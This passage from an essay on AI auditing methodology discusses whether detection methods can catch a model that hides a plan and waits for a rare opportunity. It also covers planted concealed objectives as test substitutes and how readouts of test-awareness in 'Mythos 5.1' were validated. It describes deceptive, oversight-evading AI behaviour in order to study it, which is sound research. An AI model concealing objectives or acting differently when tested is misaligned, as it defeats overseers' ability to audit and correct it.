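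Success with small incidents does not show that a method would detect a model that was hiding a plan and waiting for a rare opportunity, because such a model might produce no small incidents. Models with planted and deliberately concealed objectives are the closest substitute, but their faults may be easier to find than natural ones. A claim that no such plan exists can therefore be supported within scope at best, and a laboratory should keep the safeguards it would need if the claim were false.

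### Every test assumes something

A sceptic may object that the standard only moves the circularity elsewhere. A null control is valid only if the control lacks the mechanism, and a known-answer test is valid only if planted faults resemble natural ones. Checking these assumptions requires further tests, which have their own assumptions, and so on without end.

This objection would be serious if the standard promised certainty, but a test can avoid the loan validator's circularity while assuming many things, as long as the belief being tested doesn't decide the result. Suppose an auditor assumes that a set of emotional-support conversations came from real users. She could still find that references to grading are rarer in those conversations than in simulated ones, or just as common, so the claim about Mythos 5.1 could still fail. If she instead assumes that a readout is correct whenever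 it describes what a model in that situation would probably think, the claim cannot fail, because she has already assumed the answer.

The auditor's other assumptions may still be wrong, but she can test them separately, just as researchers found the faulty assumption about carbon-14 by comparing radiocarbon dates with historical records. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to decide which readouts showed awareness of a test. Two of them judged 186 readouts by hand, and the model's judgments matched theirs 97 per cent of the time. These two had helped develop the tool, so they may have shared its designers' ideas about what awareness looks like. People outside Anthropic could judge the same 186 readouts without knowing which came from tests, and their answers could differ.
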